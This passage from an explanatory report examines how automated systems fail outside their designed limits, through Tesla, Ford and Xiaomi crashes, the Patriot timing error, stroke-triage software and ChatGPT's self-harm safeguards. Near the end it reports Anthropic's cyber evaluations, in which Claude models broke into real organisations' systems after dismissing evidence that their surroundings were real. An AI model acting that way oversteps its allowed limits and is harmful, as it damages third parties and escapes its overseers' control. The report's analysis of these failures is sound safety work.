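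As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed EA25001 or that Ford had recalled BlueCruise, so the investigation appears to remain open. The planned tests could show how well this generation of sensors can recognise a stopped car at highway speed in the dark, a question the NTSB chose not to examine.

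## Other crash cases: the wrong road and the wrong obstacle

Both Fords were on highways that Ford had approved for hands-free driving. In three earlier crashes in Florida, Teslas were on roads that did not meet the conditions in Tesla's manual. In a fourth crash, in China, a Xiaomi car was on a suitable road and within the speed range of its emergency braking, but the braking did not cover the obstacle in its path.

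### Williston, 7 May 2016

Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In the owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer as a feature for roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps", meaning roads with no cross traffic.

US Highway 27A near Williston looks similar, with two lanes in each direction and an earth median, but side roads join it at ordinary junctions. A Model S was heading east with Autopilot on when a truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath. The crash tore off the car's roof and killed its driver.

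The truck driver should have given way. But according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, and the Tesla driver neither braked nor steered. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, or about 1%.

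The car did not react either. Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for vehicles crossing it. None of the other carmakers NHTSA asked reported having designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's crash avoidance systems had no design defect.

The limit on road type therefore also limited the obstacles Autopilot would meet. Autopilot could not reliably recognise a truck from the side, and a driver who kept to roads with ramps would rarely meet a truck side-on. But a driver who did not know the reason for the rule could easily think a straight, fast, divided highway was similar enough to a permitted road.

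Tesla enforced some limits in software and left others to the driver. Autopilot would not start unless the driver's seat belt was fastened, and it held the car to 45 mph when it could not detect the speed limit. Tesla gave the limit on road type only as written guidance.

The car already had much of the information it needed to enforce that limit, because it used a digital map to sort roads into "preferred" and "non-preferred". Earlier in the trip, the software classed State Road 24, which has no central divider, as non-preferred and capped the cruising speed at 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as preferred and would have allowed 90 mph, although the speed limit was 65 mph. US-27A had a divider, which is apparently what the software checked for, but it lacked the ramps that the manual required.

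### The request to block use on the wrong roads

The NTSB concluded that drivers would keep misusing such systems unless the systems worked only in the conditions they were designed for. In September 2017, in recommendation H-17-41, it asked six makers of Level 2 cars (BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla, Volkswagen and Volvo) to add safeguards that enforce this limit. In a companion recommendation, it asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that makers had complied.

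The NTSB can only make recommendations. By January 2020 it had rated five carmakers' responses acceptable but had not closed the matter with any of them. Tesla had sent no official response. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a method of checking, but would use its powers if it found a pattern of defects.

During another NTSB investigation, Tesla argued that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

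This argument had some official support, because NHTSA's 2016 policy on automated vehicles applied the concept mainly to Levels 3 to 5, where the driver no longer supervises. But the definition in J3016 covers driving automation in general, including Level 2, and Tesla itself had documented the conditions it designed Autopilot for. The NTSB concluded that the driver's role made enforced limits more necessary, because Level 2 systems have more limitations than the higher levels. David Kidd of IIHS had already told NHTSA that these systems should enforce their own limits instead of relying on users to do it.

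Tesla requires the driver to stay attentive, but the driver at Williston had hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes. A maker that relies on attention to make every road acceptable needs good evidence that drivers will pay attention, and this driver's behavior is evidence against that.

### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

After Williston, Tesla shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel before getting a warning. In the 2016 car, the first warning came after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph, and at lower speeds there was usually no warning. A September 2016 update cut the delay at higher speeds to two or three minutes on preferred roads, and locked the driver out of Autosteer after three ignored warnings. By early 2019, the delay at 69 mph was about 25 seconds.

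It was still too long to help in the next crash. Just after six in the morning, a driver was commuting in a Model 3 at 69 mph on US Highway 441, where the limit was 55 mph. A truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but began crossing the highway without stopping. The car went under the trailer and lost its roof, as in the Williston crash, and its driver died.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports that the driver turned on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel. The first warning would have come about 17 seconds after the crash.

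Thirty-four roads and driveways join US 441 in the five miles around the crash site. Tesla also told investigators that it had not designed the warning and emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. The road, the obstacle and the speed were therefore all outside the Model 3's designed limits.

The driver took the same route every day and had owned the car for about three months, so unfamiliarity does not explain this crash. The driver's wife said the driver had researched Teslas for several years before buying one and was vigilant when using Autopilot.

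If Tesla had limited Autosteer to the roads described in its manual, the driver could not have switched it on on this road. It is harder to say whether that would have saved the driver's life. The truck began to cross no more than about four seconds before impact, and by the braking formula used earlier, a car at 69 mph needs about 1.8 seconds of that to stop. A driver steering by hand would have had roughly two seconds to respond, which is enough for someone watching the road but not for someone looking away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

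The case for blocking Autosteer is stronger in the Williston crash. The driver left the wheel alone for most of 37 minutes, and could be that inattentive only because Autosteer worked on those roads.

The NTSB attributed the Delray Beach crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on Autopilot. It named Tesla's design as a contributing cause, including the company's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It also named NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking that carmakers had set such limits.

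Later in 2020, the NTSB changed the status of its request to Tesla from awaiting a response to "unacceptable response", according to the safety magazine ISHN. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy raised the matter again in 2021, when Tesla was testing newer software on public roads. PBS reports that she wrote that Tesla was testing it without first fixing the design shortcomings behind three fatal crashes. In its 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB contrasted Ford's software restriction on hands-free driving with the reliance on drivers to choose suitable roads that it had found in its Tesla investigations.

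### Key Largo and the verdict against Tesla

Eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee dropped a phone while driving a 2019 Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Benavides, who was 22, died and that Angulo was severely injured.

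The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits over the accidents they describe. In August 2025, the jury in Benavides v. Tesla found Tesla 33% responsible, which left about two-thirds of the blame with McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to the electric-vehicle site Electrek (2026).

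Tesla argued that the car had no defect and that a carmaker should not have to pay for a driver's recklessness. Its lawyers said the verdict "defies common sense", according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Tesla also objected that the jury had heard about public claims its chief executive, Elon Musk, made for Autopilot. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it.

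Tesla fairly points out that a driver who bends down to find a phone at 62 mph is dangerous in any car. The jury seems to have accepted that, because it gave McGee the larger share of the blame. But McGee's recklessness does not settle whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on that road. Tesla had described Autopilot as a feature for roads without cross traffic, and the NTSB had asked the company to enforce such conditions 19 months before the crash. Benavides and Angulo had no control over McGee's driving or where Tesla let Autopilot run.

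The verdict is weaker evidence of why a crash happened than the NTSB's reports, because jurors don't publish their reasoning. It does show that a jury can hold a maker partly responsible even when the driver's conduct was plainly worse.

The verdict may not stand, because Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, and its allies asked the court to throw out the verdict and to reject any legal duty to add features that are not standard in the industry. Their argument is weaker if the feature in question is a limit on where the system works, because the NTSB had found in 2017 that cars could already check whether a road suited the system. But a safeguard's technical feasibility does not by itself create a legal duty to install it.

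Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla. If the court upholds the finding of liability, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. There was no public sign of a ruling by early December 2026.

### The Autopilot recall

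A jury looks at one crash. NHTSA looked at 956 in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. The NTSB had asked for such an investigation in 2020, as the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records. According to the motoring site InsideEVs, NHTSA found trends in 467 of the crashes:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
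| The car left a slippery road, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

These numbers do not give a crash rate without mileage, but they show that the system can be used beyond its designed limits in more than one way. The 145 crashes on slippery roads involve a limit on road surface conditions, which neither a speed cap nor a map of approved highways would enforce.

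Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports that in 78 crashes, drivers had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer to avoid the hazard. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

NHTSA reasoned that Autopilot needs constant supervision, but its controls and warnings did not do enough to keep drivers supervising. Some drivers would predictably stop paying attention, and avoidable crashes would follow. After Williston, the agency had asked a different question, whether the emergency braking worked as designed, and found no defect. In the new investigation, it treated drivers' predictable behaviour as something the maker had to design for.

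Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, before the investigation closed. According to NHTSA, the company had concluded that the controls "may be insufficient" in certain circumstances. The recall covered about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads, and the remedy was a software update. According to Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, the update included extra checks on drivers who use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or while approaching traffic lights and stop signs, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

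Extra checks away from those highways make sense only if drivers can still use Autosteer there. The update therefore made it harder for drivers to ignore the road on an unsuitable highway, but it did not prevent them from using Autosteer there, as the safeguard the NTSB requested in 2017 would have.

NHTSA had doubts about the remedy within months. On 25 April 2024 it opened an inquiry, described in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the update dealt adequately with misuse, confusion about which mode the car is in, and use in places the system is not designed for. According to Quartz, the agency opened the inquiry because updated cars had kept crashing and because of its own preliminary tests.

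Those doubts remain despite the recall's high completion rate. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, had received the update by January 2026. That is an excellent result for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers behave differently.

### Tongling, 29 March 2025

Late in the evening, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, eastern China. Its highway assistance system, Navigate on Autopilot, was on. (The system is Xiaomi's and has no connection with Tesla's Autopilot.) Fortune (2025) reports that the car had already sounded alerts because the driver did not seem to be holding the wheel. It then warned of an obstacle about two seconds before impact, and the driver took over. The car hit concrete at about 97 km/h (60 mph) and caught fire. The three people inside,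 all university students, died.

Xiaomi said afterwards that the car's emergency braking worked at up to 135 km/h (84 mph) but did not respond to objects such as cones and barriers. The SU7 was well within that speed range, but the system did not cover the kind of obstacle in its path. A buyer who knew only the speed range would have expected protection.

Xiaomi probably excluded barriers to limit false braking, since barriers line most expressways and a car on a bend briefly points straight at one.

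Unlike in the Ford crashes, the car gave a warning, so some part of it had detected an obstacle. At 116 km/h, a car travels about 64 metres in two seconds. Full braking from that speed on a dry road takes about 59 metres, including the distance covered while the brakes build up force, so a car that braked fully at the moment of the warning might just have stopped in time. No driver could have reacted fast enough to do the same. A driver who took two seconds to respond, as the distracted drivers in Horrey and Wickens's simulator did, could have stopped within 64 metres only from about 72 km/h or less.

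Handing control back two seconds before a crash therefore follows the rule that a Level 2 driver is in charge, but it gives the driver no real chance to avoid the crash. The earlier alerts weaken this criticism somewhat, because a driver who had kept both hands on the wheel and watched the road might have seen the obstacle well before the car detected it.

Nearly all of this account comes from Xiaomi, which has a stake in how the crash is described. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the company gave the police its driving and system data. But Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire* reports that Xiaomi had not yet had access to the wreck when it gave its account of the fire. The two outlets also describe the obstacle differently, which matters because the limit in question is the type of object. Caixin Global describes a concrete divider, while Yicai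 Global mentions both a guardrail and a concrete post.

TechNode (2025) reports that the transport bureau in Tongling set up a task force to investigate. No official finding appeared to be public by early December 2026. Such a finding could also separate the cause of the crash from the cause of the deaths. People who said they were relatives of the victims claimed that the doors would not unlock. If that is true, working doors, as well as better braking, could have saved the three students.

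The crash drew attention partly because these systems had spread so quickly. Highway assistance was appearing in Chinese cars priced below 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. As more people use the systems, they encounter more situations the systems do not recognise, even if each car is as good as before. Chinese regulators moved to tighten the rules for driver assistance within months, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

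### The four cases compared

| Crash | Limit crossed | Who could have known | Did the product block the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Road with junctions; crossing truck | Tesla, which wrote the limit; the driver, from the manual | No. It would have allowed up to 90 mph |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Road with junctions; crossing truck; high speed | Tesla, which also knew of Williston and H-17-41; the driver, from the manual | No |
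| Key Largo, 2019 | Road with an intersection | Tesla, as at Delray Beach; the driver, from the manual | No |
| Tongling, 2025 | Concrete obstacle | Xiaomi; the driver, only by knowing which objects the braking ignored | No. The road and speed were both acceptable |

A block based on road type would have kept Autosteer off in the three Florida crashes if Tesla had applied the definition in its manual instead of the looser one in its software. It would have made no difference at Tongling, because an expressway is the kind of road highway assistance is for. There, Xiaomi would have had to design the emergency braking to recognise more kinds of object, or limit the car to a speed at which the driver had time to stop after the warning.

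## Cases from medicine, defence and chatbots

In the car crashes, the relevant limits were speed, light, road type and obstacle type. For other products, the limit can be how long the product runs without a restart, what people use it for or how long a conversation lasts.

### A Patriot battery that ran for 100 hours

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there did not engage the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's timekeeping. The Patriot's computer, designed in the 1970s, ran ordinary software rather than AI, but the case is useful because anyone can calculate where the system's limit was.

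The Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They also expected crews to move it often to avoid detection, so it would run for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, the Army generally put Patriots in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 mph.

When a Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and then looks only in that part of the sky, called the *range gate*. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer then had to convert into seconds. One-tenth has no exact value in binary, much as one-third has none in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds with every tenth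 of a second it counted. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the error grew to:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The range gate moves off target by the distance the missile travels in that time:

shift = speed × clock error ≈ 2,000 metres per second × 0.3433 seconds ≈ 687 metres

GAO's figure of 687 metres implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because a Patriot loses its target at a much smaller shift than either.

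| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres (target lost) |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The rounding error would have been harmless in the use the designers intended. After four hours of running, the range gate would have been about 9 metres off for an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph. At Dhahran, the target was 2.5 times as fast and the battery had been running 25 times as long, so the shift was more than 60 times as large. The error was a real defect, unlike the deliberate cut-off in Ford's cruise control, but tests lasting a few hours would probably not have revealed it.

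The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, the office in Alabama that managed the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials knew that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, they could have calculated that this would happen after 20 hours (8 × 50 / 20), but they did not. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems continuously for eight hours or more, and wrote a software correction.

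On 21 February, the office warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. It did not say how long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The battery at Dhahran must have begun its final run around then or earlier. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

A crew that knew the 20-hour limit could have stayed well within it by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Crews told only to avoid "very long" running had to guess, and soldiers who kept a battery on for days at a time might not have considered one day very long. GAO's findings explain why the battery did not engage the Scud, but they do not show that a freshly restarted battery would have destroyed it.

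The Israelis had noticed the shift because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but decided not to use them, fearing that the recorders might unexpectedly shut the system down. That was a reasonable worry in wartime, but it left the Army dependent on Israeli records to learn how the Patriot was performing.

### Stroke software that sorts scans but does not diagnose

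Some strokes are caused by a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries, and patients tend to do better if doctors treat it quickly. Hospitals can buy software, much of it based on AI, that checks brain scans and flags those that seem to show such a blockage. The software is for *triage*, which means deciding which scans a doctor should read first. The doctor who reads the scan still makes the *diagnosis*, which means deciding whether the patient has a blockage.

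The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sent health care providers a letter in 2022 titled *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. The agency wrote that information from real-world use suggested providers might not know what the software was for, and warned that using it for diagnosis could lead to missed diagnoses, injury or death. The letter does not give the number of hospitals involved or patients injured, so it shows that the regulator saw a danger but not how common the misuse was.

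Suppose that 100 patients have a blocked large artery, and that 80 of the blockages are in arteries the software was designed to check. The software flags 72 of those 80 but none of the other 20, because it was not designed to look for them.

| Use of the software | 72 flagged patients | 28 patients with no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A doctor reads their scans sooner | A doctor still reads their scans, in the normal order |
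| Diagnosis | Treated as having a blockage | Treated as having no blockage |

The software is equally accurate in both rows. With triage, a missed blockage means some delay for the patient, perhaps more than without the software, because flagged scans move ahead in the queue. With diagnosis, the patient could miss out on the treatment altogether. A developer could therefore test the software honestly, report its accuracy correctly and still have no evidence that it is safe as a diagnostic tool.

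The 20 patients whose arteries the software does not check are in much the same position as a cyclist in front of a Mach-E travelling at 55 mph, because the system is on but does not cover them. Not all products cover every artery in the brain, so the FDA told providers to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer which arteries their software covers.

Hospitals have understandable reasons to rely on the flag. Vivek Bansal, a physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient when time is short. A fast tool is tempting under that pressure, and the more often its flags are right, the more readily staff will take a missing flag as a sign that nothing is wrong.

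The FDA's letter was only a reminder. Clinicians may still use medical products for purposes not on the label, as the trade publication BioWorld notes. The agency repeated its advice in July 2023, after a study it had funded was published, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*. The FDA also said that such software may not perform in practice as it did in the data from before it went on sale.

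A medical product can also fail when doctors use it on the wrong group of patients. Khlaaf gives the hypothetical example of a program that classifies skin cancer and was trained on images in which some groups were poorly represented. The program is more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign in patients who are not white. This limit is easy to overlook because the program will give an answer for any photograph of skin.

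More recently, tools with no specific medical purpose have spread into medicine. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors' growing use of speech-to-text software to write up consultations. It cites research that found invented material in patients' records, including racial commentary, violent language and treatments that had never taken place. The example does not prove that hospitals exceeded a stated limit. But an invented sentence does more harm in a medical record than in the minutes of a meeting, so an error rate that is tolerable for minutes may not be tolerable for medical records.

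### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), the company reported that these safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could "sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

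OpenAI did not say how many messages make a conversation long, so its users, like the Patriot crews, did not know where the limit was. OpenAI had a better reason for not giving a number, because there may be no single number to give. The Patriot's clock error grew at a fixed rate, but a chatbot's behaviour also depends on what the person writes. The company could still publish how often the safeguards fail after 10, 50 or 200 messages.

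Restarting is also a poorer remedy for a chatbot than for a Patriot, where switching the system off and on cleared the error and lost nothing of value. Starting a new chat may restore the safeguards, but it can also remove the earlier messages that showed the person was at risk. OpenAI recognised this problem in August 2025, when it said it was working on safeguards that would carry over from one conversation to the next.

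#### The Raine case

The statement came amid public concern about the death of Adam Raine, a Californian high school student who died by suicide at 16. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its reply to the court, called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that Raine had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

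OpenAI also attributed the harm to misuse, including "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use", according to the technology site TechSpot. OpenAI argued that Raine had broken its terms of service, which forbid users from asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reports.

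These are the claims of two sides in a lawsuit, and suicide rarely has a single cause. The 100 referrals do not settle the matter, because a safeguard can work many times in a conversation and fail later, a weakness OpenAI had described. It is harder to accept that the use was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to people in this situation and so clearly expected some of them to use the chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

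#### What OpenAI has changed and measured

A week after its August statement, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would introduce parental controls and send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described an updated model that OpenAI had developed with the help of more than 170 clinicians.

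The company next worked on recognizing warning signs that build up slowly or are spread over several chats. Its main new measure, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), is the *safety summary*, a short factual note about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

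| Published | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide | 91% of responses as intended, up from 77% |
| October 2025 | Long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures | Over 95% reliability |
| May 2026 | Long single conversations about suicide and self-harm | Safe responses improved by 50% |
| May 2026 | Long single conversations about harming others | Safe responses improved by 16% |
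| May 2026 | Suicide and self-harm risk spread over several conversations | Safe responses improved by 39% |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are hard to turn into a limit that a parent or a school could use. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the failure rates should be much lower in ordinary use. The results also depend on what counts as a good answer, and the clinicians who graded responses for the October update agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

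OpenAI did not give the starting point for the 50% improvement, so the figure is difficult to interpret. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most two-thirds before the update, since the new share can't exceed 100%. If it rose by 50 percentage points, it was at most half. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing in at least a third of these test conversations, only months after OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a different set of long conversations. The later tests may have been harder, but a high score on one set of long conversations still does not establish that the safeguards hold in long conversations generally.

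OpenAI has also brought its tests closer to real use. For an update to its GPT-5.6 model in August 2026, it ran the mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that is how most people use ChatGPT. Testing only the most careful setting could have missed problems that occur in ordinary use. OpenAI also included tests specifically for users under 18 for the first time.

#### The dispute in late 2026

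In May 2026, OpenAI called recognising risk that emerges over time a "difficult, long-term challenge". After an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed, the company also wrote that test conditions will never perfectly match those in actual use. It concluded that, as well as testing, developers should begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause it. OpenAI did this with the internal model, suspending access until it had written new tests and strengthened the safeguards. This is much easier with a small group of employees than with a chatbot that is already open to the public.

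Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also allege that it released one model after another without enough testing, and that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings cases on behalf of people who say ChatGPT harmed them, announced further suits in the same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Filing these suits does not establish that the allegations are true.

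OpenAI and the states disagree less about the facts than it may seem. OpenAI has said since 2025 that its safeguards are weaker under some conditions, and the states object to safety claims that omit those conditions. A parent who has read only that an app is suitable for teenagers has no reason to think its safeguards might depend on the length of a conversation.

### Why general-purpose models have no clear envelope

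The makers of stroke software can state its purpose in a sentence, and the FDA can compare a hospital's use with that sentence. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable statement of purpose. Its user decides what to use it for, and can move from homework to tax to chest pain within a minute without any sign of having crossed a boundary. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a man who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Whatever a court decides, it is hard to say whether he used the product beyond its designed limits, because nobody has defined them.

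A chatbot's terms of service do not show where the product works. A company can forbid users to ask about self-harm or to rely on the chatbot's answers, but the developer may never have tested a use that the terms allow.

#### What an operational design domain would contain

In 2023, Khlaaf proposed writing an ODD for AI systems of every kind, including general-purpose models, and set out five categories for it.

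| Category | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Health, law, finance |
| Users and agents | The people who use, supervise or are affected by it | End users, people whose data it processes |
| Vector | The part of the system from which harm could arise | Training data, the model, the interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that might suffer more of the harm | Age, disability, race |
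| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Data, computing power, money |

Assessors would choose one application and go through the other categories, asking what could go wrong in each combination. They would rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, add measures to reduce it, then rate it again. A model sold for health, law and education would need three separate assessments. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than approving vehicles in general.

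*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) proposes that evaluators of generative AI declare an *operating environment* and an *operational envelope* before testing. The operating environment consists of their assumptions about where people will use the system, and the operational envelope is the range of behaviour they will accept from it there. The similar term "operating envelope", as used for cars, refers to conditions rather than behaviour. Experts in each field supply its vocabulary and facts, while the steps of the evaluation stay the same. Evaluators could then compare a chatbot in two languages without translating every question word for word.

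*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) is about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. It treats the ODD as a set of approved situations and has software check that the agent stays within them and block any part of a plan that would take it outside. The ODD can include rules as well as abilities. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but not be allowed to at certain hours. Once an agent leaves its ODD, every later guarantee about its safety no longer holds.

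#### The difficulties

Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 fields of application, 16 roles for people and 19 protected characteristics, which make 5,168 combinations even without the other two categories. Assessing one application at a time reduces this to 304, which a hospital could manage but a small company would struggle with. Nobody can list every situation even for cars, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes that tests cover all the essential scenarios in the original design, but a general-purpose model has no such design.

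Assessors also need to know how likely each hazard is. Khlaaf leaves that problem to future research because a machine-learning model's design specifies the learning process but does not determine what the model learns. Engineers therefore cannot deduce the model's failure rate from its design and have to rely on tests that may not resemble real use.

A list of categories can also omit a limit that matters. None of Khlaaf's five categories covers the length of a conversation, so an assessor who followed the list in 2023 could have missed the weakness that OpenAI reported two years later. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own categories, but they may not think of every one that matters.

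Finally, someone has to detect when the product leaves its ODD. A car can check its speed against a set limit or its position against a map. A chatbot would have to judge from the words alone whether a question about a headache is small talk or a request for medical advice, and it would sometimes be wrong. It would have to refuse often enough for the limit to protect people, but not so often that it was of little use. Carmakers face the same trade-off with false braking.

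These difficulties are greatest for a single ODD that covers everything a model can do. A deployer that builds a narrower product on the same model, such as an assistant that only books hospital appointments, can state the product's purpose, test it for that purpose and have it decline other requests. Customers do pay for breadth in a general chatbot, and developers may object to written limits on those grounds. But developers should still write the limits down, and the chatbot's breadth is a reason to be careful about general claims of safety.

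Even a written limit fails if nobody checks that it holds. Anthropic's cyber tests of its Claude models were meant to run in isolation but were connected to the internet by mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the models broke into real organisations' systems, and calls this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, however, Anthropic concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. Proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but the lack of it explains only how the models reached real systems, not why some of them carried on attacking.

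## Surveys and experiments on telling users the limits

When a product doesn't enforce its limits, safety depends on users knowing and following them. Investigators compared the wording of Ford's owner's manual for the Mustang Mach-E with how the car worked, which helps show how much a user could have known about the car's limits.

### What Ford told its drivers

Ford wrote in the manual that collision warning and emergency braking detect moving and stationary vehicles ahead at up to the car's top speed. It warned that the systems may perform less well at night and have a limited ability to detect "vehicles at night without tail lights". It did not mention that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The NTSB calls the information on emergency braking "somewhat conflicting" and says it is unclear whether the system should have been expected to help in the two fatal crashes.

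A careful reader could easily have expected it to help in San Antonio. The Ford was well below its top speed, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, so the caution about tail lights did not apply. The only caution left was a general remark about darkness, and a reader could not tell from it whether the car would brake a little late or not at all.

A clearer manual would not necessarily have prevented the crash. In its analysis, the NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either case. The evidence is much better for San Antonio, where the driver had owned the car since it was new and showed knowledge of BlueCruise when talking to Ford afterwards. In Philadelphia, investigators could not establish how much experience the driver had with the car, and the NTSB's formal finding on experience covers only San Antonio.

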